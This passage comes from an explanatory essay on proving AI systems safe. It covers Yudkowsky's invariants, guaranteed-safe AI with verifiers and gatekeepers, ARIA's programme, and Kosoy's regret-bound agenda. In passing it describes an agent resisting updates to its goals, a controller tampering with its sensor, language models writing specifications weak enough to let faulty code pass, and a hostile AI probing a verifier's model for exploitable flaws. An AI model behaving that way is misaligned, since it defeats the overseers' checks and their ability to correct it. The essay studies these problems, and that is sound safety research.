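The loss grows because damage in the distant future looks small when the agent makes its choice. An agent may accept a modification that loses it only ε when discounted to the present, but the loss can be much larger by the time it occurs. For example, if γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the agent's total utility can be at most 100, and the worst-case loss reaches 100 after about 920 steps. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a utility function that is off by 0.01 loses at most 2, however long it runs. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do so badly. Still, a designer who treats ε as negligible could end up with a guarantee that permits almost any loss.

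The inequality as written also has no deadline. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian say a program has "calculative rationality" if it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started computing. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A water controller could likewise return the right decision only after the reservoir has overflowed.

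One proposal is to look for the best program that a given machine can run, rather than the best action. This property is called bounded optimality. In simple cases, it is possible to prove which program is best. Suppose a machine has several decision procedures, each with a known quality and running time, and must act by a known deadline. Its best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If the procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take two, five and seven seconds, a machine with six seconds to act should use the five-second one.

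Bounded optimality, however, would make the theorem an external guarantee. Russell and Subramanian score a program by the environment states it brings about, using a utility function that the agent itself need not contain.

To keep the guarantee internal, a designer could require only that the program take the best of the actions it has time to evaluate, but a controller that evaluates only "hold" would satisfy this by holding. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an extreme case, a prior under which AIXItl, a time-limited version of AIXI that relies on proofs, never takes any action.

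### What counts as a successor

The preservation clause covers only successors, so the designer has to define what counts as one. In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action specifies both what the agent does in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step, so every change to the agent is an explicit choice. They would count it as a change when a robot plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and also when a Mars rover damages its computer by driving into a rock. They assume that the agent knows which of its actions will change it, but a real rover might not know this.

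A narrower definition of a successor would be easier to work with, but it would leave out some systems that the controller creates. Suppose a successor is any version that the controller installs through its update routine. The controller could then write a separate script that runs on the plant's server and operates the valves by a different rule. The preservation clause would still hold, because the script never passes through the update routine. If the definition instead covers everything the controller influences, the engineer it calls is also a successor, and nobody can prove a theorem about her. Tětek and colleagues doubt that a sharp definition exists for an agent that is part of its environment, because no clear boundary separates the two.

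The designer also has to decide how the program should score an action that changes the program. Everitt and colleagues describe "ignorant" agents, which predict the future as if they will always keep using their present policy. A water controller of this type would be indifferent to an update that opens the valve every hour. It could install the update without violating the inequality, so only the preservation clause would forbid it. An agent that predicts what the new version would do, and judges this by its present utility function, has a reason to refuse the update even without that clause.

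### Yudkowsky's four problems

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky divided the work into three parts: keeping an invariant stable in a self-modifying system, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and designing a framework for invariants that does not automatically wipe out humanity. He thought stability was relatively straightforward in theory and called the framework "the hard part". His view of stability now looks optimistic, since in 2019 Demski and Garrabrant still listed trust in a smarter successor as an open problem. In the 2005 message he divided the work into four problems, which correspond to parts of the schema as follows.

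| Problem in the 2005 message | Where it belongs in the schema |
| --- | --- |
| Specify a class of invariants that a self-improving system can provably keep | The form of the inequality and the preservation clause, and the range of F and U they allow |
| Given an invariant, build a system that proves it obeys it | The program P, its learner and its search, together with the proof |
| Find a protocol that turns a human intention into an invariant | The choice of F and U, and of H, ε and the other blanks where they affect what people want |
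| Intend something good | Outside the schema |

A proof that a program has the property would solve the second problem for one invariant. Yudkowsky accepted that such a proof might show only that the system is stable if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and that it would assume the chips behave as their designer specified. He wanted engineers to estimate the probability of hardware errors and make sure that a single flipped bit could not destroy the system.

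The schema does not cover whether the system's intentions are good, because the mathematics is the same for any utility function U. The same proof would hold if a saboteur gave the controller a utility function that rewards floods.

Most of the careless choices above would happen in the protocol. Yudkowsky wanted to check both that the code obeys the invariant and that the invariant matches what the programmers meant. The AI would examine the whole process that led to its creation, including the programmers' fallible reasoning, and report anything a human would call a mistake. He admitted he was still working out how to do this. He hoped for near-certainty about the transistors but suggested a figure of 90% for the match with human intentions, so by his numbers nearly all the remaining risk would come from this step. He also noted that the protocol limits the choice of invariants, because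 they must be able to express whatever the protocol produces. If every permitted invariant is about sensor readings, none can specify that the town should have water.

Programmers now face a small version of this problem when they ask language models to turn a requirement in plain English into a formal specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three things that people may mean when they call AI-written code verified: that the verifier accepted it, that the specification is formally tied to the code, and that the specification captures what the user wanted. Code can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that when a system writes the specification, the code and the proof together, a failure may come from any of them, and it can be hard to tell which.

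A false success is worse, because nothing prompts anyone to look for the mistake. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested language models that received a requirement and code that might be wrong. When the code was wrong, the models sometimes wrote a specification that repeated the error or was too weak to exclude it, so the faulty code passed verification. More advanced prompting did not fully solve this, and a method without formal specifications was better at predicting whether the code met the requirement.

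The water controller that tampers with its sensor could pass this way. The controller takes its score from the sensor, so a model that read its code might write a specification about the sensor.

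## The case for proving effects on the world instead

The water controller described above could satisfy its theorem while the street flooded. Some researchers would instead prove that the street stays dry, without proving anything about the program's aims. This external guarantee would have to hold even for an AI that was aiming for a flood.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only route to advanced AI that people can be sure of controlling, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach and proposed a more cautious version of it. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, and two of the best-known researchers in AI, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

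Dalrymple and colleagues think testing cannot provide enough confidence that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues would like AI safety to improve the way bridge safety did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

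### Proof-carrying code

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in his 1998 thesis. The supplier of a program does the hard work of finding a formal proof that running it will meet a stated specification, and attaches the proof to the program. The computer that receives the program runs it only after checking that the proof is valid, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. Early uses covered simple properties such as type safety, which rules out mistakes like treating text as a number.

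Tegmark and Omohundro want an AI to discover how to do a task, write a program that does it, and prove that the program meets the specification. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them notice what they had left out. The program that checks a proof can be short, and the one for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python. A valid proof shows that the program meets the specification even if a hostile AI wrote it, so nobody has to establish the AI's aims before using its work.

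They expect that most of the programs people end up running will not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. A network might find an algorithm, which an ordinary program would then carry out. They would also build chips that run code only if it comes with a valid proof, and drones and DNA synthesisers that check for a proof before operating.

Proving that a drone won't hit anyone is harder than proving type safety. Type safety depends only on the program and the machine that runs it, but whether a drone hits someone also depends on the wind and on where people are standing.

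### World-model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require a formal world-model, separate from what the AI has learned about its surroundings. The model takes the current situation and an output from the AI, and returns what could happen next. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated settings, an AI could write the model as a readable program, which experts in the field would audit. Some things, especially human behaviour, are too hard to predict. For these, the model can give a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the proof must then cover all of them.

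The safety specification states which outcomes in the model are acceptable, or sets a limit on the probability of unacceptable ones. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society decide collectively how much risk is acceptable. They also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, unlike a utility function with no upper limit, so that the system has no incentive to keep optimising.

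The verifier takes the AI's output, which may be a single command or an entire control program, and uses the world-model to check it against the specification. It approves the output only if there is a proof that the specification holds or a proved upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a weaker assurance, a risk estimate that would become correct with unlimited computing time. A setup that requires every output to pass such a check is often called a gatekeeper.

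### A water tank

Suppose an AI runs the pump that fills a town's water tank, which holds 10 units. The AI can pump between 0 and 4 units an hour, and the town draws between 1 and 3. In the formal world-model, if the level is x, the AI pumps u, and the town draws d, then the level an hour later is x + u − d. The specification requires the level to stay between 0 and 10.

Nobody knows d in advance, so the verifier checks both extremes. A command passes if x + u − 3 ≥ 0 and x + u − 1 ≤ 10. At level 9, a command to pump 4 units fails, because the level would reach 12 if the town drew only 1. A command to pump 2 units passes, since it leaves the level between 8 and 10. When a command fails, a simple backup program takes over for that hour. It fills the tank to 3 if the level is lower and otherwise pumps nothing, which always leaves the level between 0 and 9.

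So if the level is within the limits at the start of an hour, it is also within them at the end, and the same argument applies to every later hour. This is an invariant, like the one in the proof about the list routine. It holds whether the commands come from a huge neural network, a random number generator or an AI whose goal is to flood the street.

The proof assumes that the gauge is accurate, that the pump delivers what the verifier approved, that the tank doesn't leak and that the town never draws more than 3 units. If firefighters take 5 units when the tank is at level 3 and the pump is off, the tank runs dry. A less obvious flaw is that the model describes the level only on the hour. At level 9, the pump could deliver its 2 approved units in the first half-hour, before anyone turned on a tap, and the tank would overflow even though the theorem was still true. An engineer would probably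 notice this flaw in a model with one equation, but might miss it in a model of a power grid.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand per hour, the probability that the tank stays safe is at least 97.6% for a day, but the minimum for a year is only about 0.02%. The tank may well last the year, but the proof gives almost no assurance that it will. Yudkowsky wanted a proof of every rewrite because of the same arithmetic, but here proof cannot stop the errors from accumulating, because they are in the model that the proof assumes.

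For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and monitoring it while it runs. If the town drew 4 units, the monitor would detect that the model was wrong and hand control to a backup that relies on weaker assumptions.

The value of ε may also depend on the AI. Ordinary pumping might rarely expose the flaw in the hourly model, but an AI that wanted a flood could look for commands that expose it. An error rate that engineers measured with a harmless controller would then be far too low.

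### What the approach saves and what it costs

An external guarantee avoids many of the gaps in the schema for Yudkowsky's theorem. It doesn't require a definition of "trying" or an account of how the AI forms its beliefs. Engineers don't have to find where a learned network represents the water level, because they define x as the water level when they write the formal world-model. The guarantee also needs no preservation clause for the AI, because the verifier would keep checking commands however often the AI rewrote itself, as long as the AI could not alter the verifier.

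Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a readable model of the world will often be easier to produce than a readable version of the AI's policy, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They acknowledge that this expectation has to be tested in each field. They add that people could reuse a model and specification to check the next AI, instead of building new ones each time.

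In return, the formal world-model has to be right about everything that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires it to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Every route by which the AI can affect the world must also pass through the verifier. Both requirements can be met for a pump that takes one number an hour. But a chatbot affects the world through the people who read its answers, and whether its advice harms someone can depend on almost anything in that person's life.

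Allowing for more possibilities makes a model safer but less useful. If the town could draw anything from 0 to 12 units in an hour, no command would pass, because a tank that holds 10 units cannot absorb a variation of 12. A model of human behaviour broad enough to be certainly correct might likewise rule out every useful answer.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that strong guarantees of this kind will not be available in the near term for the threats that matter most. In his example, the Perseverance mission to Mars, engineers formally verified that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the craft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

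Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model must be accurate but need not be exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without giving the temperature, just as the tank model is right about any demand between 1 and 3. She also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann notes that the approximation has no certified limit on its error, so the robot is evidence that such models can be useful, but not that their accuracy can be guaranteed.

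Dickson's objection is strongest for biology. He argues that to prove a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to simulate it in a human body over several years, while one of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. They would also need measurements of the body that nobody can make. Ammann replies that a model doesn't need complete measurements if it allows for a range of possibilities. But that range would have to be narrow enough for researchers to prove the virus is harmless.

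A better answer is to prove less. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which would require comparing sequences with a list rather than simulating people. This seems achievable, but it would not stop a pathogen missing from the list. Advocates have also proposed proving much more. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of AI that would release a biochemical design only if the design was provably safe for humans.

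Dickson also thought the advocates were promising failure rates of zero. Ammann calls the choice between certainty and mere estimates a false one, since a proof can establish, for instance, that a part has at most a 1% chance of overheating. She is right about the 2024 paper, but Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro fairly well.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that good enough models are possible. An AI that could seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is only partly convincing, because the AI needs to be right about one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to be right about every plan the AI might try. The AI's own model might also be accurate but impossible for people to audit.

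Dalrymple and colleagues are more persuasive when they say that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit. A critic who commented on Ammann's reply objected that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but the guarantee depends on the model, and monitoring checks whether the model still fits. The same critic dismissed the idea that anyone could build models both certain to be correct and informative enough to be useful. Another commenter asked how anyone would build such a model of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a set of possible behaviours, but they don't explain how to choose the set.

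Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to transform modelling and specification until it was superintelligent. He has been right about proofs so far. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications on which off-the-shelf models wrote code that passed verification in 27% to 82% of cases, depending on the proof language. She also describes a team that used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. These successes are in software, where a specification can be exact. Ammann still considers it "genuinely hard" to get the specification and assumptions right for a real system.

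His last objection is that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine they are using. Somebody might have altered its circuits, and a chatbot's users cannot inspect the computer that runs it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann treats this as an open problem.

### What ARIA has built

That programme is the largest attempt so far to put the approach into practice. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs it with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, was the programme's first director and had set out its premises in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023). He believed people would eventually be able to build auditable models of the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on.

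Work began in mid-2024. ARIA planned to develop tools for writing models and checking proofs, and to give one non-profit £18 million to develop the AI that would use them. It also planned to test the resulting gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA funded 22 projects on the underlying theory, and by April 2025 nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

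In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million award and moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme then dropped the next round of funding for physical applications, but existing projects continued. The programme had aimed to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who took over as director while Dalrymple became an adviser, wrote in the revised plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme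 would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

This choice had a good precedent. Between 2012 and 2017, the American defence research agency DARPA ran its HACMS project, which produced formally verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers failed to break it. ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA requires machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions about attackers, and an outside team tries to break each system in eight-week cycles.

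In August 2026 ARIA moved Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area behind the programme, into a new one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA said in a note that the original beliefs still hold and that the change did not affect any active funding. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The change of direction brings ARIA closer to Dickson's position, which was to recommend formal verification for finding faults in software. The physical application featured on ARIA's page is still at an early stage. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and identified the most promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test a system. ARIA does not yet describe any result in which an AI runs a physical process under a proved limit on harm.

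## The case for proving that the system learns and serves its user's goals

The schema for Yudkowsky's theorem takes the AI's beliefs as given, and a gatekeeper relies on a world-model that people have audited. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at the Technion in Israel who leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), wants a theorem that also covers learning. It would show that an AI learns enough about its surroundings to act well in them, and that it learns what its user wants and pursues it.

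Her main statement of this programme is *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which she has since updated with notes on newer results. She hopes for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let researchers prove a given AI design is aligned, under assumptions that engineers would then check. She thinks experiments alone aren't enough, because without a theory nobody can be confident that the results extend to larger systems or different algorithms. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a failure of this kind, in which a model does well on its training objective but still acts unsafely in a different setting.

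### Regret

Regret is the amount by which an agent's reward falls short of what the best policy for the true environment would have earned. If that policy earns V* per step on average, the regret over T steps is

R_T = T · V* − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the agent's rewards and E is the expected value. A regret bound is a proved upper limit on R_T for every environment in a stated class. AIXI does well on average over the environments in its prior, but a regret bound covers each environment separately, including whichever one is real.

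Many bounds have the form R_T ≤ c√T. If c is 1, the agent loses at most 100 over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 a step, and at most 1,000 over a million steps, or 0.001 a step. The average loss shrinks towards zero, and in this sense the agent learns.

A bound like this rules out some programs that satisfy the schema. The water controller that always gave a probability of 0.5 that the pipe was sound would hold the water back forever. If the pipe is sound, holding scores 2 a day and releasing scores 10, so the controller's regret grows by 8 a day and reaches 80,000 after 10,000 days. No bound proportional to √T allows regret to keep growing at a constant rate.

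A regret bound is therefore an external guarantee. It requires writing down in advance only a class of environments that contains the true one, whereas a gatekeeper requires the true environment itself. But the class can't be too broad. In Kosoy's example, a terminal gives a reward once the agent enters the right password and resets after a wrong one. With a password of 20 random bits, the agent needs about half a million attempts on average, although the environment has a short description and no mistake does lasting harm. She hopes to prove a bound that treats such a password as noise rather than something the agent should have learned.

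### Errors that cannot be undone

Ordinary regret bounds fail when the environment contains a trap, a state that permanently reduces the reward the agent can get. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) considers an environment in which an agent gets a reward of 1 per step as long as it chooses action *a*, but 0 forever once it chooses *b*. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to guess. If its first action is *a* with probability p, its expected regret over 10,000 steps is at least 10,000(1 − p) in the first environment and 10,000p in the second. Whatever p is, at least one of these bounds is 5,000 or more.

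Most published guarantees avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and ignoring lasting damage from earlier ones. Algorithms designed for broad classes of such problems explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Kosoy considers this unacceptable for surgery or for controlling a spaceship.

She addresses this by letting the agent delegate. At each step, the agent can either act itself or let an advisor act and watch what happens. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small probability of taking the best action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each pairing a possible environment with a description of how the advisor behaves in it.

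The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor. It also drops hypotheses that have become too improbable. In the two-action example, the agent delegates once, sees the advisor choose a, rules out the second environment and can then work alone.

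Kosoy's bound applies to an agent that discounts the future by a factor γ at each step, so it effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Its regret grows as this horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows as the horizon to the power 1/4. With a horizon of 10,000 and constants of 1, the regret would be 1,000 and the agent would delegate ten times.

The real constants are much less favourable. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, the advisor takes the best action a tenth of the time, and recoverable mistakes cause no loss. Even if the one constant Kosoy leaves unspecified is 1, her formula guarantees an average loss below 0.1 only for horizons longer than about 280 billion steps. The algorithm may do far better than its worst-case bound, but the theorem gives no practical assurance even for a problem this small.

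In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) do without the list of hypotheses and allow infinitely many states. Their agent assumes that what it has learned in one state carries over to similar ones, and it asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states. Its regret and number of requests both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. However, the regret bound grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the dimension of the state space. With ten dimensions and a constant of 1, the bound allows a loss of about 6,600 over 10,000 steps.

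Their definition of regret also compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent that matches a mediocre mentor has no regret, whereas Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor. An agent seems able to do without help only in familiar surroundings. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain, and shows that the agent cannot learn safely if every situation is far from anything it knows.

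### A world that fits none of the hypotheses

The delegation theorem assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. As Demski and Garrabrant pointed out, an agent smaller than its environment cannot count on this. Other agents make the problem worse. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe a related difficulty for learning, which is that a strategy that does well against every opponent in some class may not itself belong to that class. Two players who both use it would then each face an opponent they had not allowed for.

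Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel. Each hypothesis assigns an action a set of probability distributions over what might happen, instead of just one, so it can describe the predictable part of the world and leave the rest open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) mentions a household robot that could use fixed probabilities for the objects it moves and a set of probabilities for the people around it. The agent judges an action by its worst expected reward over the set. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow sets of possibilities in a gatekeeper's world-model, but an infra-Bayesian agent has to learn which set is right.

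Suppose each release of water succeeds with probability p and otherwise floods the street, so that its expected score is 110p − 100. Under one hypothesis, p is between 0.9 and 0.99 and can change from day to day in any pattern. The expected score for releasing is then only −1 in the worst case, so holding, which scores 2, is better. Under a second hypothesis, p is between 0.94 and 0.97, so the expected score for releasing is at least 3.4.

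Regret here is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best score that a true hypothesis guarantees. If both hypotheses are true, an agent with low regret must average close to 3.4 or more. If the agent has only the broad hypothesis, it can hold the water forever with no regret, even if p is 0.99 every day and releasing would have averaged 8.9. So a guarantee of low regret is useful only if the class includes a reasonably narrow true hypothesis.

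The theory of these bounds has advanced quickly. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved a regret bound proportional to √T for a large class of bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options and its choices don't change the options it has later. Appel and Kosoy then worked out which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow as a power of T with an exponent below 1, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

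In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case in which each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. A simpler version repeats one action for a block of steps and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. It keeps an ellipsoid of the averages it considers possible, and enlarges it whenever a new average falls outside. Because the ellipsoid starts small, the agent is optimistic at first and tries actions whose worst case looks good. It never has to learn about possibilities that don't occur. Over T steps, the simpler version has regret of order T^(2/3), and the full algorithm achieves √T apart from logarithmic factors. But they also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so those problems almost certainly have no efficient algorithm.

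*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, built for toy problems whose state never changes. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. It also chose well in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing a thousand dollars. This result is relevant to the two identical water controllers that burst their shared pipe, because in both cases the agent's surroundings depend on how it decides as well as on what it does.

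These results do not cover traps, because each choice or episode starts afresh. The delegation theorem covers traps but requires the true hypothesis to be exact. Kosoy expects researchers will eventually have to merge such results into one theory.

### Finding out what the user wants

In all of these theorems, the designer supplies the reward function. Kosoy's proposal, computational superimitation (first called PreDCA, then physicalist superimitation), would replace it with the user's own goals. The AI would infer those goals from the computation in the user's brain that produces their behaviour. That computation determines what the user would do in every situation, including ones that never arise and so can't be observed.

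The proposal builds on Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Their hypotheses describe physical states and computations together, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe is running. For each hypothesis about the universe, superimitation would then:

1. find the agents among those computations, using a measure of agency that Kosoy has proposed;
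2. identify which of them is the user;
3. discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one;
4. infer the user's utility function.

The AI evaluates policies under each remaining hypothesis with the utility function of the user in that hypothesis, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility overall. To identify the user, Kosoy suggests switching the AI on in a room with one person, who can read its screen and whom it can see through a camera. No other agent would have such a close causal connection with the AI early in its operation. The AI would infer the user's goals only from the user's life before the AI began to influence it, so it would gain nothing by changing what the user wants. It would then pursue those goals with much more computing power than the user has.

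Averaging over different possible users is also a problem because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so a user whose scores happened to be ten times larger would get ten times the weight. Kosoy doubts that a simple average is the best method and suggests Nash bargaining, which picks the policy that maximises the product of the possible users' gains over a fallback policy. Rescaling a user's utility function does not change which policy is picked.

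Kosoy would call an AI aligned if it approximately maximises the user's expected utility, according to the user's own beliefs. The definition doesn't need to require better beliefs, because an AI that starts from the user's beliefs and sees more evidence will end up better informed than the user, by the user's own standards.

Nobody has proved that superimitation meets this criterion. The system can infer the user's goals only if the user's behaviour determines a utility function, at least roughly. Kosoy conjectured that this is true of an ideal agent whose prior is known, but she later added a note saying that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true. Matching the user's beliefs depends on a second, informal conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start from similar priors and share most of their evidence.

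Two ordinary agents could come to believe very different things about the world. If Alice is much more influential than Bob, for example, she has more reason to suspect that somebody is simulating her. A physicalist agent reasons about which computations are running anywhere. A simulation of Alice's surroundings would have to include Bob, so if both are physicalist agents, they should give that possibility similar weight. The argument is plausible, but it applies to the user only if humans reason like physicalist agents, and Kosoy says this is unclear.

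### Filling in the schema

The table sets Kosoy's programme beside the main parts of the schema.

| Part of the schema | What the programme puts there | Progress so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Histories H | Every history that can arise if at least one hypothesis is true | Theorems for bandits, episodic problems, and finite environments with an advisor |
| Beliefs M_h | Beliefs accurate enough to keep regret low | Theorems in the same cases |
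| Feature identification F | The computations that the universe runs | A mathematical framework |
| Utility function U | The user's utility function, inferred from their program | Conjecture |
| Actions not taken | Hypotheses in which outcomes can depend on the agent's policy | Some theorems and a toy agent |
| Allowance ε and deadline | An average loss that shrinks over time, with a limit on computing time | Theorem for linear bandits |
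| Preservation clause | A theory of agents that improve their own reasoning | Research under way |

The learning theorems cover the part about beliefs better than the other parts. They further assume that one of the system's hypotheses is true, at least as a partial description. Where there are traps, they also need an advisor who never makes a fatal mistake.

Regret bounds are weaker than the schema in one respect, because they limit only the total shortfall, whereas the schema limits the shortfall of every action to ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a regret of 100 over 10,000 steps could consist of 100 steps on which the agent earned nothing when it could have earned 1, and those steps could come at any time.

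The theorems also don't replace the preservation clause. A rewrite that ruined the AI's goals would be a kind of trap, but the delegation theorem doesn't cover it because its model separates the agent from the environment, so nothing in the environment can rewrite the agent.

### Can any computer do this?

AIXI, the starting point for the programme, is uncomputable. When there are traps, approximating the best plan is NP-hard even with only a handful of simple hypotheses. Kosoy replies that superimitation specifies what the AI should optimise, not how to compute it. In small environments, efficient algorithms already approach the ideal without tracking every hypothesis, and she hopes something similar will be possible in richer ones.

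That would require a language for hypotheses that can describe the real world but still lets an agent find good policies quickly. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, takes a first step with efficient algorithms that predict highly repetitive sequences, making few mistakes when a short program of a certain kind generates the sequence. For instance, a program with one line that writes "01" and twenty lines that each double the result produces more than two million symbols. This is progress on computability, but predicting a fixed sequence is much easier than acting in a world that responds. The hardness results for bandits suggest that the efficient cases may be narrow.

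Learning a user's goals could require a great deal of communication, even with unlimited computing power. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies a human and an AI who exchange messages until they roughly agree on how good the outcomes of a task are. If they start from different priors, the number of messages Nayebi's protocol may need grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the task. A task with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states. If they share a prior, the number of messages needn't depend on the number of states.

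Kosoy's design assumes that the AI and the user have similar priors, which makes the problem easier. She expects the remaining difference to be modest, and to matter only because of traps, where the AI cannot make up for a bad prior by learning. Nobody has measured a human prior, so it is hard to check how similar the two would be.

### Do people have utility functions?

Critics often object that people are too inconsistent to have a utility function. Kosoy points out that when people learn they have an irrational habit, they usually recognise it as a mistake and try to correct it. She takes this as evidence that the habit reflects limited information, limited thinking time or noise rather than what the person wants. She also argues that calling an AI "aligned" presupposes that people have fairly well-defined values. The concept of a person's values can be useful without being exact, just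 as astronomers can usefully speak of the sun's centre of mass although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. If a person turns out to be more like several agents, or to have goals that change over time, she would extend the theory.

This is a good defence of using an idealised model of people, since any precise account of alignment needs one, but it does not show that the idealisation gives a single answer. Two utility functions might fit a person's program about equally well yet imply that very different futures are best, and the failed conjecture suggests such ambiguity could arise even for ideal agents. The advisor in the delegation theorem is also idealised, because real surgeons and pilots occasionally make fatal mistakes.

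### From theory to engineering

The proved results concern bandits and small environments, while companies build large neural networks. Kosoy thinks it is plausible that deep learning already exploits the kind of structure she is looking for. If so, her theory might eventually explain today's systems. She gives research on explaining deep learning low priority, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable. She also argues that a theory improves engineers' judgement even when they don't use it for calculations, as the concepts of heat and entropy do for engine designers.

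She plans to solve the basic problems first, then develop superimitation from an informal idea into a rigorous toy model, and then into a model realistic enough to build in favourable circumstances, such as a world that has stopped all other work on AI capabilities and has 100 years to spare. Researchers would also have to answer questions from outside computer science, for example about the human brain. The final system could be anything from a formally verified implementation to an algorithm only loosely based on the theory, with a convincing argument that the differences don't matter. In 2023, superimitation was still an informal idea.

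Kosoy is fairly optimistic that the programme can solve alignment, but much less sure that it can do so in time. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, which lists CORAL's team as herself and Appel, asked for money to hire a third researcher but raised nothing. The group had spent about $400,000 in the year before the appeal, some of it from ARIA and MIRI.

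## The case against expecting any such proof

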